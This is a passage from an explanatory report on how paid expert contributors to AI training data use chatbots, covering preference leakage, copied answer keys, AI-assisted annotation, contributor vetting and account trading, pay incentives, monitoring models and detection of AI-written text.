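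The average excess was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias doesn't appear in every pair. It also depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the data. The excess was 8.9% when other models from the same series replaced GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, and 2.8% when the replacements came from different series in the same families.

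Experts who paste in a chatbot's answers are partly training the buyer's model to imitate that chatbot, without the buyer's knowledge. Li and colleagues mixed human-written answers with increasing shares of one model's answers and found that the bias grew with the share, with no clear threshold below which it was absent. Comparisons seem less dangerous in this respect than example answers. When the large models supplied only preference labels, the excess fell to 5.2%.

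The judges mostly failed to identify their own students' answers, but a simple classifier identified the student correctly 82% of the time. Much of the bias seems to come from style. In a later test, when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the excess for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

The effect on public rankings looks modest. Three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues treat as trained on GPT-4's output, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on LMArena, which ranks models by human votes. A buyer needs to know which models contributed to the data to reliably choose a judge unrelated to them.

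### An answer key taken from a model

Copying does more damage in a test. If the author of a 100-question exam takes every answer in the key from model M, which gets 80 of them right, M will score 100%. Suppose model N would get 90 right, its errors are unrelated to M's, and the two never give the same wrong answer. N will then match 90% of the 80 correct entries and none of the 20 wrong ones, so it will score 72%. A model that made no mistakes would score 80%.

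Such a test measures agreement with M. Even a partly copied key can rank the models wrongly. If the author's own answers are all correct, M scores higher than N once the author has copied more than 26% of the key.

Test labels copied from one company's model can also raise the score of another company's model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowd workers, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 label remarks from community conversations in New York with themes such as "vaccine hesitancy". The two models' labels agreed more with each other than either set did with the crowd's. Llama 3.1's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and superfluous labels, was 0.44 against the crowd's majority labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's.

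### AI help that improved the data

The clearest evidence for AI help comes from the Chinese company Skywork AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built reward models from 26 million comparisons. Annotators could use search engines and chatbots. They had to search when a comparison depended on a fact, and they used a model to run code when it depended on whether a program worked. They could not rely fully on a model and remained responsible for the final choice.

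The team later relabelled a set of these comparisons in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the annotators' original ones. The first column of results covers objective pairs, whose labels are not controversial, and the second covers subjective pairs, on which people may reasonably differ.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
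| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI and people together | 87% | 77% |
| AI and people, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

AI tools raised people's agreement with the reference labels by six points on objective pairs but by only one on subjective pairs. This makes sense because a model can find a source or run a program, but it can't look up which of two condolence letters is kinder. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the original annotators also had AI tools, so the combined methods resemble how the reference labels were made. The table therefore measures agreement with a particular procedure, which may not be the same as being right.

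A second experiment doesn't have this weakness. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the team trained a reward model on each set and tested it on outside benchmarks. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score by 0.4 points, from 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had model-written guidance for each pair, and 3.2 points when they had the full set of tools. The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the first two results may be hard to tell apart, but the third is clearly better.

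People were still necessary, because filtering the comparisons with AI alone improved the score by only 0.1 points in a related test. The models that Liu and colleagues used are now well behind the best, so AI alone would probably do better today. Most of their annotators were not specialists in the subjects they judged, so search and code tools may help specialists less.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, studied the usual work of the specialists who maintain the Global Terrorism Database, which records attacks described in news reports. The specialists filled in nine details for each of 212 events, such as the country and the number of people killed, sometimes with a model's suggestions and sometimes without. They adopted about 60% of the suggestions and worked 25% faster with them.

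The experts accepted the suggested country 92% of the time but the suggested location only 40%, partly because a "location" could be anything from a region to a single site. Experts who hadn't seen the suggestions gave the same answers more than 55% of the time, so most of the accepted suggestions were probably what the expert would have written anyway. The suggestions still needed checking, because when the news reports lacked a detail, most of the models Gu and colleagues tested identified this only about a quarter of the time and otherwise made up an answer.

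The experts also agreed with one another more when they had AI suggestions. They may have made fewer mistakes, or they may have accepted the same wrong suggestions, so the study is better evidence that AI help saves time than that it improves the data.

### When people adopt the suggestion

The experiment with the New York conversations shows how much suggestions can change people's answers. Schroeder and colleagues recruited 410 crowd workers through Prolific, gave each remark to five of them, and kept the labels that at least three chose. Some workers saw only the remark, and others also saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

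Without suggestions, the workers' majority labels included 40% of those GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, they included between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Telling the workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The number of remarks labeled as coming from people who based their decision to get vaccinated on data rose from four to 19 with suggestions. A health department planning a campaign with these labels might have drawn quite different conclusions about what persuades people.

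GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key, although GPT-4's own labels hadn't changed. Five people had reviewed every remark, so this key would have looked well checked. The assisted workers felt more confident in their answers but did no better on questions that tested their understanding of the task. They also spent longer on each remark, 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54 for the unassisted group, although some of this time went on an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

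Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Specialists may resist it better than crowd workers, though Schroeder and colleagues did not test any specialists. But judging tone, or how much detail a patient needs, is more like judging these themes than identifying the country where an attack took place.

Anchoring depends a lot on what the AI shows people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had crowd workers judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average worker. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI's 60.5%. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

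The researchers then tried ten ways of helping the workers. When the workers saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and quotations from sources, they improved, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. A buyer can therefore give experts the evidence a model has found without its assessment. But the benefit disappeared as the workers gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. Experienced experts might gain little from any of this help.

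### Human judgements are unstable without AI

Keeping AI out doesn't guarantee good data. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once on a 0–100 scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

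In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36% of pairs of similar requests, but this overstates the inconsistency because some of those requests did differ in how harmful they were. Among pairs that meant the same thing, ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29%. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Nobody has shown that the new verdicts were better, but a result that depends so heavily on which raters the buyer keeps is not very reliable.

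These were ratings, and people may be steadier when they compare two answers side by side. Wu tested comparisons differently. Fifty Prolific workers each made 20 comparisons. For four of the 20, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why it was better. Workers objected only 9% of the time.

Some then praised details found only in the answer they had rejected. In about a third of cases, though, their reasons fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they had a preference even if they missed the switch. The page also showed only one answer, whereas annotation tools often keep both on the screen. The experiment is therefore better evidence that written reasons prove little than that the choices were random.

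Experts also disagree with one another. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), three doctoral students with engineering experience judged 43 suggestions for improving websites. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.38 when they worked alone and 0.72 after they discussed their answers. The discussion may have corrected oversights, or the more persuasive students may have swayed the others.

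Noisy comparisons may therefore come from the experts' own inconsistency rather than from AI. A buyer can measure that inconsistency by giving each expert a few of the same comparisons again a week later. If physicians reverse their own choice on a third of the pairs about tone, the buyer probably needs clearer instructions or fewer questions about tone, and a stricter ban on chatbots won't help much.

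### A ban, disclosure or built-in help

A total ban on AI help is the simplest arrangement. *ProfBench* (2025), a test of models on professional reports, banned language models at every stage of the work. Its 38 contributors held doctorates, MBAs or equivalent experience, and wrote 80 tasks with 15 to 60 grading criteria each. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point, so even well-paid experts working under a ban needed a lot of checking.

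If contributors obey a ban on AI, the buyer gets the independent human judgement it pays for. But some may ignore the ban, as some crowd workers did when Veselovsky's group asked them not to use AI. A ban also takes useful tools away from honest contributors, and Skywork AI's results suggest that this could make their factual judgements worse.

The second arrangement is to allow AI but require people to report it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) did this for its 2026 meeting. Reviewers had to disclose any use of a language model, even to improve their grammar, and remained responsible for everything they submitted. These reviewers are academics who judge one another's papers, usually without pay, so they have similar skills to expert contributors but different incentives. The organisers could reject a reviewer's own papers as a penalty, but a data vendor has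 no equivalent penalty.

Disclosing AI use doesn't show how much of the judgement was the person's own. A later rule, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, therefore requires reviewers who use AI for any part of the text to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. It treats using AI to write the original, or submitting a final review that differs substantially from it, as misrepresentation. The organisers can then see what the reviewer thought before using AI. However, a dishonest reviewer can still have a model write a rough "original", and a buyer of expert data would face the same problem.

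Disclosure of AI use works only if contributors lose little by it. An accountant who expects to lose the fee for admitting it will leave the disclosure box empty. The buyer can pay for disclosed work but keep it out of the uses where independence from AI matters most, such as answer keys.

In the third arrangement, the buyer builds the AI help into the task. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) asked 599 Prolific workers to compare how two AI assistants had handled private information. Each worker marked what the assistants' answers had leaked or left out, chose the better answer and wrote a reason. The worker saw an AI-written comparison only after these steps, and could then revise the marks, choice or reason before saving them.

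This order preserves an independent first judgement and still gives experts a chance to catch an oversight. The buyer also knows which model helped and can avoid using related models as judges. The buyer should keep both versions of each judgement. If experts change 15% of their choices after seeing the analysis, and nearly all the changes are towards the AI's view, the buyer can have other experts check a sample of those changes without the AI. Built-in help removes one reason to consult a chatbot before the first judgement, but it can't stop someone from doing it.

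Nobody seems to have compared the three arrangements among paid experts. Built-in help looks best for large sets of comparisons, where the buyer already controls the software experts work in. Disclosure suits long written work, which experts do in their own software. A ban makes most sense for small, valuable sets that must be independent of any model, such as an answer key or the gold questions used to check other experts' work. These sets are also small enough that the buyer can afford supervision.

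### A rule that contributors can follow

Whatever AI help a project allows, contributors need to know what the rule covers. Honest contributors could interpret a rule like "Do not use AI to complete tasks. Basic tools are fine" differently, and a dishonest one could use it to defend almost anything, because basic tools can include AI. A grammar checker can correct a comma or rewrite a whole paragraph. A search engine may put an AI-written answer above its results. A cardiologist in São Paulo may think in Portuguese and translate the final comment with a program that is itself a language model.

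For physicians who compare medical answers, a clearer version might be:

> Choose the better answer and write your reason before you consult any AI model. You may search for guidelines and journal articles at any time, but read the source itself, not an AI summary of it. You may correct spelling and grammar one error at a time, but do not accept rewritten sentences. You may translate your finished reason if you also submit the original. If you used AI in any other way, describe it in the box below. You will still be paid for this task.

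A clear rule describes actions, because the same product can do harmless and harmful things. ICML's *LLM Policy*, from another machine-learning conference, also does this. The more permissive of its two reviewing policies forbids reviewers to ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI's ban on Grammarly and translation tools for its reviewers is stricter and may exclude some good people whose English is weak, but nobody has to guess whether those tools are allowed.

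Grammar help matters more when the wording itself is training data, as in an example answer. If a physician uses it in a comment on a comparison, it doesn't change what the reward model learns, because only the physician's choice goes into training. Style played a part in preference leakage, which suggests that a lawyer who has a chatbot polish every paragraph of an example answer will pass on some of the chatbot's style to the model, even if the legal analysis is entirely the lawyer's own.

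### What to allow for each kind of work

Experts have to supply different things for different tasks. An accountant who has written a first list of rubric criteria can ask a model for missing ones, because the buyer can still see what the accountant contributed. Someone who tries out test questions on models should tell the buyer which models they used, because keeping only the questions that one model fails will lower that model's score relative to other models' scores.

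| Work | What the expert must supply | Harmless help | Help that destroys the value | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The choice and the reason for it | Looking up facts, running code, correcting grammar in the reason | Asking a model which answer is better before choosing | Any AI opinion seen before the final choice |
| Example answer | The analysis, the decision about what to include, and the wording | Finding sources, checking references, correcting spelling | Submitting a model's draft with light edits | The model used and the passages it wrote or rewrote |
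| Rubric | The criteria and how much each is worth | Asking for missing criteria after writing a first list | Submitting a model's list as one's own | The first list and the model's suggestions |
| Grading | The decision on each criterion | Searching the answer for a passage, checking a calculation | Copying a model's grades | Any grade changed after seeing a model's view |
| Test question | The problem and the specialist knowledge behind it | Trying the question on models to see whether it is hard | Having a model invent the problem | The models tried and their answers |
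| Answer key | An answer that the expert worked out or checked independently | Running calculations, consulting original sources | Recording a model's answer without solving the problem | Any model that contributed to the answer or the check |

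## Choosing, identifying and paying experts

A ban on AI achieves little if contributors lack the expertise to work without it, or can open a new account after losing the old one. A vendor can reduce both problems by checking contributors' identity and expertise before work starts. The buyer can also try to arrange pay so that contributors gain more from honest work than from cheating, though this is difficult.

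### Checking knowledge and identity

Many countries have public registers of doctors and lawyers, so a vendor can look up an applicant in minutes and catch people who have invented a licence. The register doesn't show that the applicant is the doctor whose name they gave. Credential checks are also little help in fields such as banking or software, where people often learn on the job and nobody keeps a register.

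Tests measure knowledge directly, but an applicant who takes one at home can have a chatbot answer it. Live testing, such as Mercor's AI interviews, makes this harder. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article about work at Mercor, follows a writer given the pseudonym Katya. The AI interviewer asked her specific questions about her CV, and she later had to install monitoring software.

During an interview like this, an applicant can still read a chatbot's suggestions off a second screen. A human examiner or a supervised test centre makes this harder but costs more. If a supervised test costs $200 per person, testing 40 accountants costs $8,000, which is less than 2% of the cost of an order for 2,000 rubrics at $240 each. The vendor also gets samples of each accountant's unaided work to compare with what they later submit from home.

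The person who passed the test must also be the one who does the work. Under the privacy policy of Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contributors, Scale may collect selfies, images of government ID and audio or video recordings at signup and periodically afterwards to verify identity and skills, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Repeating the check makes it harder to hand a verified account to someone else for long.

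These checks reduce contributors' privacy. Scale can keep the verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb objects to web trackers and to biometric checks that workers must pass to earn money. Scale calls the allegations unfounded, and regulators have not ruled on them. A physician with other ways to earn money may prefer to leave rather than submit to repeated face scans, whatever regulators decide.

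A licensed accountant who plans to paste every question into a chatbot will pass all of these checks.

### Scale AI's Bulba project

The best-documented failure of vetting occurred in "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that was supposed to supply specialists to train Google's AI systems. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, relays an investigation by the business magazine Inc., which obtained internal documents and interviewed former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

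A former manager at Remotasks, another Scale platform, told Inc. that there were "no background checks whatsoever". Clients required certain degrees for some projects, but nobody verified that contributors had them. The manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, recalled that Scale's staff once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team, and that the spammers then spammed all of its tasks. There were too few people to track them down, and many got paid. Some who were caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's real location.

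Scale's countermeasures were crude. It told supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting ChatGPT's writing. In various memos, it also called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes honest specialists in those countries and does little against anyone who can fake a location.

A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed Scale had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". That doesn't contradict the documents' strong evidence that contributors submitted spam. The claim that degrees weren't checked is less certain, because it relies on former contractors' memories. How much bad work reached Google is unknown.

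Vendors appear to check contributors more now. Outlier says that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, and Mercor interviews applicants and checks their backgrounds. But no vendor seems to publish how many impostors its checks catch or miss, so a buyer has to test the checks itself. The buyer could pick 20 contributors at random and ask the vendor for proof of each one's qualifications. If one in ten contributors were unqualified, the sample would include at least one 88% of the time.

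The buyer should draw those names from the delivered tasks, not the vendor's list of experts. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* describes an investigation by the journalism outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" had been left idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages.

### Rented and sold accounts

The person using a verified account may not be the person who was verified. Outlier pays according to the contributor's country, so an account in Spain or Canada is worth more than one in Kenya. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporting fellows went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade such accounts.

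One reporter posed as a resident of Spain called Bartolome. "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number, wanted to use Bartolome's phone number and ID to open an Outlier account. Felix connected through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from a private home and is harder for a platform to recognise than a VPN. Outlier sent its confirmation to the Spanish phone and asked for a photo ID, and the reporter stopped there. Felix claimed to get ten such accounts ready for work a day.

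Another trader, "Rehan", offered an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. He asked for $70, then $30 more for software, then another $50. The reporter paid the first two sums and received nothing.

In a second test, the reporters offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. They spoke to six interested Kenyans. One said the Canadian owner of his current account let him keep half. Another sent images with dates, project names and the address of the Italian proxy he used. A third, who said he ran a team covering maths, physics and chemistry, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

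This is strong evidence that people try to trade accounts, but weaker evidence that the traded accounts work. The reporters never obtained one, and the traders had reason to exaggerate. The images and the complaint about blocked accounts suggest that some people work under other names and that Outlier catches some of them. They don't show how much of Outlier's data comes from such accounts, or whether anyone rents out the account of a surgeon or a tax lawyer.

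A selfie at login is a weak defence, because an account owner who gets a share of the earnings can take the selfie and then hand over the session. A check at a random moment during the work is harder to plan for, especially if the owner and the worker live on different continents.

### What a contributor can lose

Experts who pass every check still have to choose between doing the work and having a chatbot do it. For someone who cares only about money and time, honest work is the better choice if

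chance of being caught × loss if caught > value of the effort saved

Suppose a task pays $240 and takes an accountant three hours alone or half an hour with AI. If the accountant values an hour at $80, using AI saves time worth $200. With a 5% chance of being caught, the accountant must stand to lose more than $4,000 for the risk to outweigh that saving. This is because an accountant who always used AI would be caught about once in 20 tasks, and over 20 tasks would save time worth $4,000.

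Withholding one payment is therefore too weak a deterrent, because it adds an expected cost of only $12 to a shortcut worth $200. The vendor would have to catch more than 83% of cases for the expected loss to exceed the gain. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers on Prolific paid for nearly all AI-assisted submissions, so workers there usually risk even less.

Losing the position is a greater threat. One contractor Cox interviewed called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP." But contributors who are removed lose only the amount by which the work would have paid more than their next-best option. An accountant who makes $95 an hour and could make $55 elsewhere loses $40 an hour. At ten hours a week, that adds up to $4,000 after ten weeks.

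The same penalty therefore affects people very differently. A lawyer who could bill a client $400 an hour would lose little income by losing one of the jobs that PYMNTS listed at that rate, but may worry more about reputation. Losing a job would hurt someone like "Jen" far more. Futurism reports that she had a doctorate but was living with her sister and relying on food stamps when she applied for Mercor work at $55 an hour.

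The loss also depends on whether contributors can come back. Mercor told Cox that it removes people "from the project" for using AI, which leaves open whether they can join another one. According to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, workers in private WhatsApp groups teach one another to use AI models for their tasks, hide their location and keep several accounts in case they lose one. Someone with three accounts loses much less when a vendor closes one, so identity checks also help deter AI use.

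Wrongful removals weaken the incentive to be honest. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that files Scale left open to the public labelled some contractors as "cheating" and named others who had been "mistakenly banned". Suppose a vendor removes the contributor after 5% of AI-assisted tasks and 1% of honest ones. Using AI then raises the risk of removal by only four percentage points, so a contributor who gains $200 per task by using AI must stand to lose more than $5,000 if removed. With a $5,000 loss, the vendor's mistakes also cost honest experts an average of $50 per task, and some will leave or ask for higher pay.

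### Insecure work

Someone who expects a project to end within days has very little future income to protect, even at a high hourly rate. Katya's first Mercor project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. The introductory call for her next project was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. Bianet describes the same insecurity in jobs that pay $150 an hour or more.

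Poorly paid workers have more reason to rush and take on too much work, but they also have more to lose if they get caught. According to a study cited by Futurism, about 86% of data workers struggled to pay their bills in the previous year.

Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports irregular work and AI use among the same workers but doesn't show that one caused the other. On Prolific, workers used ChatGPT more on tasks that paid better, although those tasks also took longer. Raising pay alone may therefore do little to reduce AI use.

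A buyer can give experts more to lose by promising further work to those whose early work proves sound. It can also hold back part of their pay until the project ends. If it held back $40 of the $240 due for each task, an expert would have to finish 100 tasks before $4,000 was at stake. Experts would have to trust the vendor to pay, and some have little reason to. One worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended their account, citing a breach of policy, before paying them anything.

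### Paying by the task, by the hour or for quality

The table applies different pay schemes to the accountant's task. The gain from using AI is the $200 worth of time saved, plus or minus any difference in pay. The last column assumes a 5% chance of being caught.

| Pay scheme | Pay for three hours unaided | Pay for half an hour with AI | Gain from using AI | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
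| $240 per task | $240 | $240 | $200 | $4,000 |
| $240 per task, but nothing after two hours | $0 | $240 | $440 | $8,800 |
| $80 an hour, true hours billed | $240 | $40 | None | None |
| $80 an hour, three hours billed either way | $240 | $240 | $200 | $4,000 |
| $180 per task plus a $60 quality bonus | $222 | $234 | $212 | $4,240 |

Paying by the task rewards speed, whether it comes from skill, carelessness or a chatbot. Strict time limits make this worse, because a careful expert who runs over can go unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, reports that contributors to some Outlier projects could continue at a lower rate after running out of time, but received nothing if they didn't finish within the extra time. A teacher with a doctorate spent two hours reworking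 a document and faced getting nothing because one flagged problem remained. None of the workers in the article says they used AI because of the timer, but it gave them a strong reason to consider it.

Unpaid training adds to the pressure. John, a future doctoral student in Britain, did 36 hours of paid work at $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he effectively earned $11.25 an hour.

Hourly pay removes the financial gain from using AI only if experts bill honestly. It also gives them a reason to work slowly, or to finish with a chatbot and bill for time they didn't work. The buyer then needs some record of what they were doing, which careful experts may find intrusive.

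A quality bonus discourages AI use only if AI does worse than the expert on whatever the buyer measures. Under the table's assumptions, 70% of unaided rubrics and 90% of AI-written ones earn the bonus, so the bonus makes cheating slightly more attractive. If only 40% of the AI-written ones earned it, the gain from using AI would fall to $182. The same problem affects bonuses for correct answers to gold questions or for agreeing with other contributors.

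A small bonus doesn't necessarily push people towards outside tools. In a pilot for *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people answer questions with a chatbot's help, researchers offered Prolific workers extra pay for accuracy on maths questions. Accuracy rose by only three percentage points, too little to suggest that many workers used other tools. When workers corrected a wrong answer after using the study's chatbot, the new answer matched the chatbot's in 63 of 66 cases. This is weak evidence that the bonus didn't encourage outside tool use, because another chatbot would probably have led workers to the same correct answer, and workers who already had one on the screen had little reason to open another.

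### A model of monitoring and pay

A company that buys comparisons has to decide how to check contributors and how to base pay on the results. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse the two decisions together using a principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) whose effort it can't see.

The agent here is a contributor who chooses η, the share of comparisons to judge carefully, and flips a coin for the rest. A higher η takes more effort. The company wants careful work but sees only the results of n checks. It can have an expert judge some of the same comparisons and count how often the expert and the contributor agree. Or it can give the contributor some of their own earlier comparisons again and count how often they make the same choice, which Liu and colleagues call self-consistency monitoring.

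With either method, the chance that a check shows agreement is

(1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how much the check reveals about the contributor's care. On close calls, an expert's judgement reveals little. If careful contributors and the expert each prefer answer A 70% of the time, they will agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of such comparisons. A coin-flipper agrees on 50%. This gives a c of only 0.16.

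Telling careful and careless contributors apart therefore takes many checks. On three of the four public datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, a company would need to check roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per contributor, even with the best possible test. It could almost as well pay the expert who does the checking to do the work instead, but it would then need a way to check that expert.

Self-consistency is more informative if careful people reliably repeat their choices. In their main simulations, Liu and colleagues assume that a fully careful contributor repeats 99% of their choices, which gives a c of 0.98. The repeated ratings of chatbot answers suggest that real people may be much less consistent. But even someone who repeated only two-thirds of their choices would have a c of about 0.33, about twice the expert's 0.16 on close calls.

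The model is then used to compare two contracts. A binary contract pays a base salary, plus a fixed bonus if enough checks show agreement. A linear contract pays steadily more as the share of checks that show agreement rises. Both leave the company worse off than if it could see η directly, because careful contributors sometimes fail checks through bad luck, and people who dislike risk will accept that possibility only for higher pay.

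Liu and colleagues prove how fast this shortfall shrinks as the number of checks grows. It is proportional to

1 / √(I × n × log n) for a binary contract

1 / (I × n) for a linear contract

where I = c² / (1 − c²η²) is the information in one check, with η set at the level of care the company would choose if it could see it. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its earlier size with a binary contract and to 25% with a linear one. Near the threshold, one unlucky check can cost a contributor the whole bonus, while under a linear contract it costs only a small part of the pay.

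They also prove that no contract can make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than a linear one does. These results describe what happens as the number of checks grows large, so a bonus could still work better when a company makes only 20. The results also depend on contributors disliking risk. If contributors don't mind risk, a suitable linear contract has no shortfall, however few checks the company makes.

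The model deals only with carelessness, and its advice could backfire when contributors copy from AI. A chatbot shown the same two answers twice will usually pick the same one, so a contributor who copies every choice would look extremely consistent and earn close to the maximum. An expert's check can expose copying, but only on comparisons where chatbots and experts tend to disagree. A buyer who ties pay to self-consistency therefore needs a separate check for AI use.

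### Warnings and requests

Asking people not to use AI costs almost nothing, but experiments on whether it works have so far involved few specialists. In July 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) randomly divided 720 crowd workers among nine versions of a summary task. The versions differed in whether they asked workers directly, indirectly or not at all to avoid AI, and in whether they made AI harder to use by showing the original text as an image or preventing copying and pasting. The rate of AI use was up to 24% despite an explicit request. Showing the text as an image would be a much weaker obstacle today, because current chatbots read images easily.

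A warning may also change how people use AI without stopping them. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, gave 21 people a chatbot to help them write opinion pieces and warned about half of them that a detector would scan their writing. Another 251 people then judged the texts in pairs. With about ten writers in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect of the warning.

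A large buyer could run a better experiment on its own project by asking a random half of its contributors to sign a pledge not to use AI, then comparing how often its checks flag each group's work. If the buyer checked one task per person and the pledge cut the flagged share from 10% to 5%, it would need about 430 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Fewer flags could also mean contributors had got better at hiding AI use, so the buyer should compare a sample of each group's work with what the same people write under supervision.

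## Detecting AI use from text, hidden instructions and work records

The result of such an experiment depends on how well the buyer can distinguish assisted work from unassisted work. A buyer can examine the finished text, hide an instruction in the task material that only a model is likely to follow, or record how the contributor works. Researchers have measured the error rates of text detectors and hidden instructions fairly well, but mostly on articles, essays and peer reviews. Comparable figures for work records are scarce.

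### Readers who know how chatbots write

Some people are very good at recognising AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to label 300 English non-fiction articles as human or AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers also rated their confidence in each label and explained it in a paragraph.

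Four readers who seldom or never used chatbots for writing did little better than chance on a batch of 60 articles. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at four out of five on average. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing or editing, but had no training in detection, caught 93% of the same AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. These five judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote misclassified only one, an AI article labelled as human. Because none of the 150 human articles were flagged by majority vote, the true false positive rate on such articles is probably below 2%.

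Individual readers were less reliable than the vote. One took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer and missed all 30 AI articles in a batch where the model had been told to avoid typical AI wording. Another wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects, who may not use detectors, are in the same position as these individual readers. At the study's rate of $2 per reading, a panel of five would cost $10, about 4% of the price of a $240 rubric.

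A panel might do worse on rubrics than on articles. The readers in the study relied most on word choice (mentioned in 53% of their explanations) and sentence structure (36%), and a list of tax criteria gives them much less of either to judge than a magazine article does. The AI articles also came from 2024 models. A buyer can test its own readers cheaply by having them judge a mix of rubrics, some written by accountants under supervision and others by a current model.

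### Detectors on full-length text

An automatic detector gives a text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Some open-source detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since models tend to generate likely words. Pangram, a commercial detector, was instead trained to distinguish human from AI writing using large collections of both.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on passages of about 500 words. The 495 human passages came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists and predated ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, most of them fiction. When three leading models wrote passages from a prompt of a few words, each detector flagged at least 99% of those passages.

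The detectors did worse when the models were first given five passages by one author and then imitated that author's style. They missed between 10% and 18% of these imitations overall, and between 24% and 29% of the scientific ones. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Google's Gemini wrote. Scientific prose, like much expert writing, has strict conventions, which may leave fewer differences between a person's writing and a good imitation.

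General-purpose models have also become good detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models one text at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none, and each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Two of the researchers work for Pangram and Google DeepMind, but Epoch AI got similar results for Pangram on ordinary text. Older advice against asking a chatbot is out of date, although it still fits GPT-4o, a 2024 model that judged only 55% of a smaller sample correctly.

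The newer models can often also name the company whose model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of texts by models from eight other companies. A buyer who finds AI-written answers in a batch could use this information to avoid choosing a related model as a judge.

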